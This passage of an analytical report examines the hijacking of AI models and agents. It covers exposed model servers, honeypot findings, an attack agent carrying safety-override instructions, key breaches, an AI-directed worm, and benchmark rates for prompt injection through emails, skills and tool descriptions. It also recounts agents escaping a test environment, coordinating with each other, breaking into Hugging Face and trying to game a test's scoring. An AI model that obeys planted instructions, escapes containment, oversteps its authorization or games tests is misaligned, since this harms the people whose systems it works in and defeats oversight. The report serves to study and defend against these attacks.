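Some companies, however, expose servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. These servers can give an outsider a path into the company's own systems. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign against MCP servers that Pillar Security identified in January 2026. Pillar distinguished it from Operation Bizarre Bazaar, the LLMjacking campaign in the article's title. An attacker who gets into an MCP server may gain access to both a model's tools and the owner's data, as in the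 attacks on coding agents.

A stolen login session can expose more than a stolen key. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes malware that took over users' logged-in Claude sessions. The attackers used up paid capacity, and the summary mentions privacy breaches. Anthropic revoked the access, removed payment methods and refunded users.

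### What decoys have caught

Much of the evidence about exposed servers comes from honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to look like unprotected services. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that decoys run by the company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Much of this activity was reconnaissance, in which somebody checks what a server offers. Techzine reports that attempts to exploit real servers begin within hours of their appearing in scan results.

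Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes outsiders who, by March 2026, were trying to use its decoys as the model behind their own attack agents. One had given the agent a live target. Another checked which models the server had, then connected a large set of hacking tools but named no target, so Zenity concluded that this operator was still setting up and testing. The check suggests that at least some attackers care which model they get. On an exposed server they can use only what the owner installed, much like an intruder who finds a model on a laptop.

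On June 12, 2026, Sysdig recorded a similar case, in which an attacker used an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool. Sysdig called this the newest evolution of LLMjacking, but Zenity's decoys had attracted the same sort of connection three months earlier.

People who use borrowed models also take a risk. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy that somebody found and added to a service offering "free" models. The decoy then received a real coding session from a user of that service, including the session history, the results of file searches and a list of the tools on the user's computer. The decoy didn't trigger any of those tools, but a malicious operator could have read everything and tried to manipulate the agent. The user may not have known that the free model belonged to a stranger.

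Attackers also risk exposing their plans when they use a stranger's model, because they have to tell it the goal and describe the available tools, and the server's owner can record all of that. Symantec learned about its attackers this way. Running PowerShell on a victim's machine instead leaves a record of individual commands, which an analyst has to piece together.

### The agent that Symantec captured

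In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack agent sent its full instructions to a decoy run by Symantec's Threat Hunter Team, apparently expecting a real model to carry them out. Symantec published its findings on October 21. According to Markovic, the agent looked for model servers left open by default, hastily built internal test systems, MCP servers, and gateways that companies put in front of their paid AI accounts.

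The instructions described about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, breaking into websites, stealing databases and controlling networks of infected machines. They allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The hijacked model would choose the steps, and the attackers' own software would carry them out against separate victims. The operators included instructions meant to override safety controls, evidently because they expected some commercial models to refuse.

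A day later, the decoy received another request from a different address. It contained a disguised script to install software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. Markovic reports that whoever wrote the script seems to have intended it for camera servers. The decoy recorded the script without running it.

Symantec didn't run any of the agent's tools either, so its findings are evidence of what the operators intended and how they designed the agent, not of a successful attack. The figure of 100,000 actions is a limit set in the instructions. Nobody has published how many actions the agent completed on a real model or how many systems it entered. At five seconds per action, performed one at a time, a full run would take almost six days, and the model's owner might well notice the load in that time.

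The decoy in the same research logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed settings files, so the total is not a count of attacks by this agent. It also can't be compared with GreyNoise's 91,403 to show growth, because GreyNoise counted sessions, each of which may contain many requests.

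Most exposed models may also be unable to use such an agent well. In the simulated operation with Gemini Nano, the model had six tools and often ordered its steps badly when it had no plan to follow. A model of that size would probably do worse with 74 tools and a much longer task. A gateway to a company's paid account might offer a far stronger model, but that model would be more likely to refuse, and its provider could notice the abuse.

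Symantec's researchers said that none of the techniques were new, but argued that combining them in one agent lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign. Poireault quotes them as saying, "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work." This seems to describe accurately what the operators were trying to build. The decoy could not test whether an unskilled operator would get results, which depends on the model the agent connects to.

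### The OpenCode breach

A breach at the company behind OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, provides better evidence of actual losses. The company's online service, OpenCode Console, lets a team share access to AI models. According to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026), Console stores the team's keys and uses them on members' behalf, so members never see them. This reduces the number of people who could leak a key but puts many customers' keys in one place.

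On the night of October 16, 2026, attackers got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The company announced the breach the next day and said it affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It did not say how many people use Console, so we can't calculate the number of victims. In July, its chief executive had claimed about 13 million monthly users for OpenCode as a whole. The coding agent that people run on their own computers was not affected.

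杨 (2026) reports in *OpenCode 遭攻击* that some users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode told them about the breach. One user reported $400 in unauthorized charges at Anthropic. Another owed Google about €200, and Google suspended their project because of the attacker's excessive use. The largest individual loss reported in 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026) was more than $1,700. In some cases, the attackers spent the whole balance and triggered an automatic top-up.

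These sums are tiny compared with the bills in Google's report, but users still had to notice the charges. InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode та «накрутили» користувачам рахунки* (2026) reports that OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore access and refund its customers, and that OpenCode said its own refunds were under way. The refunds shift the cost from the users to the companies.

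Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed the attackers had taken. By October 18, Anthropic's Lydia Hallie had said the company had revoked all the suspected Claude keys, within about two days of the break-in. Revocation is unusually effective against this kind of theft because the attacker depends on the provider for every request. But it doesn't remove the attacker from the system where they found the keys. OpenCode's co-founder Dax Raad said attackers kept trying to break into the project's systems for 48 hours.

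OpenCode described the breach as "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires many outputs, and stolen keys could supply them to someone in a country where the provider restricts access. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, reports that OpenCode did not explain how the distillation happened. Skeptics replied that this was an ordinary breach and that nobody had proved what the attackers did with the outputs.

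The skeptics have the better case on the public evidence. Distillation would show up on a bill as high usage over a few hours, but so would reselling access or running attack agents. The providers may be able to tell the difference, since requests designed to produce training data tend to be systematic, while those from a reseller's customers vary widely. OpenCode was working with all three providers and may have known more than it disclosed. The purpose will remain unknown until one of them publishes what the requests contained.

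If the attackers' purpose was distillation, a better model would have been worth more to them, because they would have been stealing its outputs. A stolen key often lets its holder choose among the provider's models, whereas an exposed server offers only what its owner installed. 新智元 reports that the attackers targeted the most advanced models.

Zeabur, a cloud platform based in Taiwan, lost its customers' keys in the same way before OpenCode did. In August 2026 attackers broke into Zeabur and exposed customers' settings, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026), another AI-generated summary, says that customers lost money through unauthorized use and that Zeabur's founder promised compensation. In both cases, customers who had protected their own computers still lost their keys.

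### A worm that brought its own model

An attacker who relies on a stolen key can lose it at any moment. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype designed to avoid this weakness. The prototype is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, directed by an open-weight model. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, but this one examined each machine and worked out an attack for it.

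The model was small enough to run on a single data-center graphics chip (GPU). The worm was designed to install a copy of the model on any machine it took over that had such a chip. Copies of the worm on weaker machines would then send their requests to that machine. No AI company was involved, so none could refuse a request or cancel an account.

The worm didn't hijack a model in the sense used for the other cases, because its victims hadn't deployed one. It used its own model and ran on their hardware. The operators Symantec described planned roughly the reverse, using somebody else's model to direct their own tools.

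The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. They report that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but this figure appears to be 23.1 machines divided by 31.3 vulnerabilities. The worm gained control of 70% of the 33 machines on average.

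Only 44% of individual attempts to gain administrator control worked. They failed most often because the worm chose a suitable approach but wrote the attack code badly. It still did well overall because other copies kept trying the machines that earlier attempts had failed to break into. Using public descriptions, it also broke into machines through three flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended.

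Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs, so in the main experiments they ran the model on a shared pool of their own. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts to take over a machine's GPU, start the model there and launch a new copy of itself. Together, the experiments make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but the researchers didn't show one spreading through the whole network on hardware it had seized. They acknowledge that a worm starting from a single GPU might spread more slowly than theirs did.

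The network was also easy to attack. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and none ran security software that might have stopped it. A real company would have many machines without a known flaw, and a worm would waste time on them and might set off alarms. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no features for hiding, so the experiment can't show how long it would survive on a monitored network. Few office computers have a suitable GPU, although the researchers note that companies and cloud providers have bought millions of these GPUs.

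According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the experiment is stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed. The paper adds that a widely spread worm might keep running after defenders removed the machine it started from. Defenders could still stop it from spreading by fixing flaws, canceling stolen passwords, dividing the network and isolating infected machines, none of which depends on who owns the model.

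## Do more capable models obey intruders more often?

Unlike the builders of that worm, attackers who hijack somebody else's model can't pick one that obeys them. There are good arguments for and against expecting more capable models to obey intruders more often.

More capable models are better at following instructions, including planted ones. They can find an instruction deep in a long document, work out what it requires and carry it out alongside the user's task, where a weaker model might overlook it or get it wrong. In 2022 Perez and Ribeiro found that the most capable of several GPT-3 models was the easiest to redirect with simple text. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 had no tools and came before companies trained models to resist such attacks.

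On the other hand, a more capable model may be better at recognizing when an instruction doesn't fit its task, such as an instruction to send passwords to a stranger while fixing a bug. Companies also train models to rank the user's instructions above text in a file or an email. This training is separate from capability, but the companies with the strongest models can probably afford more of it. More capable models could therefore be harder to hijack even if their capability isn't the cause.

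And since most tests count only completed attacks, a weak model may look safe merely because it fails.

### The largest public test

The hijacking contest that CAISI summarized is the largest public test of whether more capable models obey intruders more often. Gray Swan AI, an AI security testing company, ran the contest over three weeks with several AI companies and government institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the full results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* in March 2026.

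The organizers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent was partway through an ordinary task. In 18, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or managing health records, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Participants could plant text in one place that an outsider might control, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specific harmful action and hid this from the user in its final message. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

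In about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, the 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. The organizers left four trial scenarios out of the final comparison. Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 of the remaining scenarios, and Opus 4.5 in only 13.

Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (r = -0.31) and not statistically significant (p = 0.3). It would account for only about a tenth of the variation between models. With 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about -0.55 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so a moderate relationship in either direction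 is still possible.

The company that made a model seemed to matter more than the model's capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. The Claude and GPT models all had low rates. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training recipe determine its robustness more than its capability does.

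### How the contest favored attackers

Participants had several advantages over real attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to get the agent to take. They could see the agent's response at once, revise the text and try again, and they could switch to another model or scenario at any time. A criminal who sends a malicious email usually doesn't know what the recipient's agent is doing, what tools it has or why an attack failed.

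Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single exchange. This seems too strong, because other features of the contest lowered the rates. The attempts counted included beginners' experiments. Attempts could count as successes only if participants submitted them for judging. And in most scenarios, a harmful action didn't count if the agent's final message revealed it.

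The requirement to hide the action lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message met the judges' conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Opus 4.5's final message met the conditions in only about 24% of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The same calculation gives about 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the contest, whose published rate was 1.3%. These estimates are rough because nine scenarios used only one of the two checks.

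Opus 4.5 therefore obeyed attackers only somewhat less often than Haiku 4.5. Much of its apparent advantage came from final messages that revealed what it had done. Such a message helps a user who reads it in time to undo the damage, but the agent has already taken the harmful action by then.

### Other tests of capability

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from October, found a similar correlation. The researchers planted 56 prewritten attacks in 40 long computing tasks, such as finding bugs and setting up servers, and ran 19 models on them without defenses. An AI judge found that the attack had influenced the agent's actions in an average of 19.6% of runs, with rates for individual models from 3.2% to 41.9%. The correlation between these rates and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was -0.28.

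This is weaker confirmation than it seems. The chart of this relationship omits three models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which were among the most capable. Their success rates, 26.3% and 12.6%, average close to the overall mean, so including them would probably have moved the correlation toward zero. The chart does include Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this isn't a sign of robustness because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

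Three models that each completed 92.5% of the tasks when not under attack had attack success rates of 12.6%, 26.3% and 41.9%. The number of steps a model took on ordinary tasks was a better predictor of attack success (r ≈ 0.50). But longer runs by the same model were no more likely to end in a hijacking, which counts against the explanation that longer runs give an agent more chances to read planted text.

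Comparing models from the same company should remove some of the differences in training, but these comparisons also give conflicting results. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks succeeded less often against larger Claude models. In the INFUSE tests, they succeeded three times as often against GPT-5 as against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones, while the larger Qwen models did worse.

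In February, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (*SKILL-INJECT*, 2026) tested another kind of attack, in which malicious instructions are added to an agent's skills. A skill is a folder of instructions and programs that teaches an agent a new job, such as making presentations. People often install skills written by strangers, much as they install software packages. The researchers ran the altered skills in the companies' own coding agents.

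Some of the instructions, such as deleting all the user's files, were so harmful that an agent should never follow them. Haiku 4.5 carried these out in 7 of 82 runs (8.5%), Opus 4.5 in 13 (15.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 38 (46.3%). Haiku had the lowest rate of the three here, although it had the highest in the Gray Swan contest. The difference between Haiku and Opus may be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain Sonnet's much higher rate.

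GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialized for programming, carried out the harmful instructions in 42.7% of runs, compared with 18.3% for the ordinary GPT-5.2. The two belong to the same generation, so the difference looks like another effect of training. Schmotz and colleagues concluded that robustness does not rise steadily with a model's size or general capability.

### The case that capability makes it worse

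Two other groups of researchers argue that capability is itself a weakness. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the descriptions that tell an agent what each of its tools does. They tested eight models on 32 cases, five times each. GPT-4o carried out the planted instructions 99.7% of the time. Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open-weight model, had the lowest rate, at 72.3%. Liu and colleagues call this a "Paradox of Capability", in which a model that follows instructions more faithfully is easier to deceive.

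There is little evidence that more capable models obey intruders more often, though the idea is plausible. Liu and colleagues did not compare the success rates with any measure of capability. GPT-4o, from 2024, was not the most capable model in the group. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 are newer and better at reasoning, but attacks on them succeeded slightly less often than attacks on GPT-4o. Most of the rates were also so high that greater capability could not have raised them much.

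Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 sometimes "failed safely" because it couldn't follow the attacker's complicated instructions. In one group of cases, it ran the attacker's commands only 15% of the time but completed 99% of the user's own requests. In three other groups, it carried out the planted instructions at least 96% of the time, so it could often follow them. A model that tries and fails has still obeyed, so if inability explains the failures, the paradox is mainly about completing attacks.

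*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar problem in a November test with newer models. Sun and Zhang connected coding agents to a robot arm, mostly in simulation. When they told GPT-6 Astra to reason for longer, the share of tasks that ended unsafely rose from 72% to 94%. They concluded that greater capability makes an agent more likely to finish a harmful task.

That may be right, but all of the increase came from tasks without planted text, so it had nothing to do with hijacking. Those tasks were harmful requests from the user, or innocent requests that were dangerous in the circumstances, such as wiping electronics with a wet cloth. On the tasks with planted text, attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 91% of the time at low effort, 82% at medium and 91% at high. These percentages fit a set of 11 tasks, in which case the difference is a single task.

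This experiment varies how much a single model reasons, which removes most differences in training. In a similar comparison using the Gray Swan data, Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks on two versions of Kimi K2. 30% worked on the version that reasons before answering, and 35% worked on the version that doesn't. Extra reasoning made little difference in the first experiment and helped the defender slightly in the Kimi K2 comparison. Neither result supports the claim that better reasoning makes a model more likely to obey attackers.

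The best evidence for the paradox may be GPT-5's behavior in the INFUSE tests. Nguyen and colleagues report that it often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack. This helps the attacker, because a user who gets what they asked for has little reason to investigate. But GPT-5.4 was just as good at the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded less than half as often, so capable models don't have to behave this way.

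### The companies' own figures

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the attacker types to the model, and 97.13% of indirect ones, in which the attacker plants text for the model to read. The failure rate for planted text was nearly 3%, a few hundred times the rate for direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect figure is more relevant to a company choosing an agent, since outsiders can usually reach the agent only through what it reads.

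Anthropic's figures suggest that its newer models are harder to hijack, though not in every respect. Its June 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5 and, by extension, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consulting firm that reviewed the card, reports that attacks on Fable 5 in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its overall vulnerability to malicious attacks on agents.

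Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. The same "Friendly Fire" attack worked on both models without modification, so better average resistance doesn't guarantee protection against any particular attack.

Figures from different cards are hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test published in February 2026. The 2.09% for Opus 4.8, a later model, is more likely due to better attacks than to Anthropic's models becoming easier to hijack. Companies can also train a model against the kinds of attack they plan to test, which makes independent tests valuable. All of these figures are at least a generation old, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17.

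### Why the same model gets different scores

Sun and Zhang's attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded 82% of the time, although OpenAI's own test puts the failure rate for indirect attacks at about 3%. The Claude 4.5 models show similar differences between studies:

| Model | Dziemian and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Schmotz and colleagues, clearly harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 8.4% | 8.5% |
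| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | not tested | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | not tested | 15.9% |

One reason is the type of attack. A model can learn to be suspicious of commands in an email, because emails are mostly information. A skill consists entirely of instructions, so the model has to decide which of them are harmful. This is especially hard when an instruction, such as copying every document to a backup server, would be reasonable in some companies and a leak in others. Without a policy that covered them, the models followed such instructions between 41% and 79% of the time. Some of the robot attacks were also hard to recognize. In one, an email gave a false limit for how far a joint could turn, and the agent changed the arm's settings to match. The agent would have needed to check the limit against another source to know it was false.

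Success rates also depend on which attempts are counted. A contest rate includes every failed idea, while researchers who write their own attacks usually test only finished ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that wasn't in the contest, had a rate of 16%. That suggests an improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants had no chance to design attacks for the newer model.

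The scoring method can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues scored each run with an AI judge, which decided whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions, and with a program, which looked for concrete traces such as a stolen file or an altered password. By the judge's count, attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time on the small model Llama-3.2-3B and 12.6% of the time on GPT-5.4. By the program's count, the rates were 16.2% for Llama and 19.6% for GPT-5.4.

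The two methods partly distinguish obeying an attacker from completing the attack. Llama could complete fewer than a fifth of its ordinary tasks, so it may often have tried to follow the attacker and left no trace. That can't explain why the program found more successes on GPT-5.4 than the judge did. Part of the reason may be that the judge tended to miss successful attacks when compared with human reviewers.

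The software around the model also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues gave their agents a bare command line. When they repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, with the same models, only 22% worked. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second try even with the bare command line, because the researchers had selected attacks that worked once. Still, the large drop suggests that a success rate measured in one product can't be assumed to hold in another that uses the same model.

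Researchers can detect a relationship with capability only if the models they test differ enough in capability. The Gray Swan contest used leading models, and Sun and Zhang tested three from one company. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with a much wider range of capability, but those models also differed in age, maker and safety training. A better experiment would give several sizes of one model the same safety training and have skilled attackers try to hijack each.

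So far, the evidence suggests that a model's capability is a poor predictor of whether it will obey an intruder. An owner who switches to a stronger model can't assume that it will be harder or easier to hijack. They would learn more from testing the new model in their own product, with the kinds of text it will read there.

### From one try to two hundred

Even a 0.5% success rate can matter, because an attacker may be able to try many times. If the tries are independent, the chance that 200 all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 tries and a 95% chance after about 600.

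Repeated attempts reduce the benefit of a more resistant model. If the coding figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are rates for a single attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 98.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 56% of the time against Fable 5. A fivefold reduction in the success rate per attempt would therefore cut the attacker's chance over 200 attempts by less than half.

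Repeated attempts are rarely independent in practice, as CAISI's tests suggested. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth attempt and nearly 100% by the 200th. The 78.6% would fit a test with 14 scenarios in which attackers eventually succeeded in 11 and failed all 200 times in each of the other three. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%, which would fit success in eight of the 14.

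The Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5 show the same thing. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, an average of about 320 per scenario across 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, participants should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13. Uneven numbers of attempts per scenario may explain some of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

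This changes the answer for an attacker who can't choose the scenario. Suppose Opus 4.5 is completely safe in 24 of the 37 scenarios and equally vulnerable in the other 13. For the average to be 0.5%, each try in a vulnerable scenario must have about a 1.4% chance of success. Over 200 tries in one of those scenarios, the attacker would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. In a scenario picked at random, that chance falls to 33%, about half of what the simple calculation gives.

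But skill can raise the chance of success, because attackers learn from their failures. In the contest as a whole, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not become steadily more effective. For some models, however, successes jumped after somebody found an approach that worked widely. One participant used small variations of a single text to succeed in 21 of the 41 scenarios, across nine models. Two hundred tries by that person would be far more likely to succeed than 200 by an average contestant. Real attackers may have less time to learn, though, since 200 strange bug reports could alert the project's owners.

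Attempts against different victims aren't independent either if the victims use the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. Suppose one planted text in 100 hijacks half of the agents that read it, and the other 99 hijack none. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but if 200 agents read each text, the one that works would hijack about 100 of them. A company whose employees all use the same agent should therefore worry less about a steady number of isolated hijackings than about a rare attack that works on many employees' agents at once.

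## What a more capable hijacked model adds to an attack

Once a model is hijacked, its capability matters only if the attacker leaves it something difficult to do, and in most known cases attackers have left it nothing difficult.

| Case | Who supplied the plan | What the model did | Permissions that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx malware (criminal) | The attacker, except for where to look | Listed files that might hold secrets | The malware's own, since it could already read the disk |
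| Planted file in a downloads folder (criminal, stopped in time) | The attacker | Tried to install a package | The user's, through the agent |
| Public issues at three AI companies (research) | The researcher | Acted on planted text | The agent's, including project keys |
| "Friendly Fire" code reviews (research) | The researchers, though the model had to decide to run the program | Ran a malicious program | The user's, through the agent |
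| Gemini Nano operation (research) | The researchers, in the more successful trials | Read files and a picture, and chose tools | The script's own |
| Agent captured by Symantec's decoy (no known successful run) | The model, working from a goal | Would have chosen every step | None belonging to the model's owner |

A stronger model would have added little to the attacks through the downloads folder and the public issues, but it might have helped the Nx attacker, who let the model decide where to search. It would have mattered most to the operators Symantec caught, because they left nearly all the planning to the model. As models improve, attackers may delegate more of the work to them.

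### Longer tasks

The best-known evidence that models can take on longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests them. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Leading models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

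A time horizon measures a task's difficulty, and the model may finish in much less time than the horizon suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A hijacked agent might therefore do overnight what would take an expert three working days, before anybody read its logs.

A more capable model's longer time horizon would be most useful for tasks such as learning the layout of an unfamiliar network, as Volt Typhoon's operators had to do. An attacker could not always make up for a short horizon by having the model try again. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

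Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the leading models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. The task length at which leading models succeed half the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, it would have reached about nine hours by November.

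An attacker who gets only one chance may care more about reliability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an 80% success rate as its threshold, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reach it on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, so it says its estimates understate what the best models can do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Newer models then exceeded its projections.

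These tests may exaggerate what a model can do in a real workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

It is hard to say which measurement better predicts how a model would perform in an intrusion. An intrusion resembles METR's tasks in that some results are easy to check, since a stolen password either works or doesn't. But a victim's network is unfamiliar and untidy, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon on well-defined tasks would probably have a much shorter one inside a real company's network.

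### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents showed how much work a group of capable models could do without a human plan. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

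The agents divided up the work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that had set up the message board handed its research to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. The successor gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR's investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

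The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that the agents escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into Hugging Face's internal network. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days. The agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, though two of the accounts were read-only. OpenAI found no evidence of broader harm to those services. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model involved was an internal research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI has since deactivated it.

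Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The investigators probably had better evidence, because they could see the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

The agents were good at breaking into systems and organizing themselves, but they also misjudged whether the attack was necessary. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the answers that the test required. They then spent days looking for a way around an automated check that they believed would examine how they had obtained those answers. The investigators believe OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

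Talos, Cisco's threat research group, concluded from the incident that the capabilities exist and "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent". That may be right for criminals who run their own agents, but a hijacker also has to get somebody else's agents to obey. No outside attacker directed the agents in July, so the incident is evidence of what such agents can complete but offers little evidence of whether a hijacker could steer them.

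The agents accepted assignments from a coordinating agent that was not their user and had no authority over them, which suggests that agents might also accept assignments from an intruder. But these assignments served a goal the agents already had, whereas an intruder who wanted a company's payroll would be asking them to pursue a different one.

The scale of the attack matters too. Hundreds of agents worked at once using computing power supplied by OpenAI, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. Someone who hijacks a coding assistant on one laptop gets only one agent and whatever usage remains on the owner's account.

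A model can be better at hacking without being more likely to exceed its authorization. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on the incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. But the test measures whether a model oversteps on its own, so the 0% doesn't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra would obey an intruder.

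### Attackers' own models

Even if a hijacked model obeys and does excellent work, the attacker might have been able to get the same work done without it. If the hijacked model completes 90% of an attacker's tasks, and a model the attacker already has would complete 80% with the same access, the hijacking adds 10 percentage points. Testing only the hijacked model would show the 90% completion rate but not how much the hijacking added.

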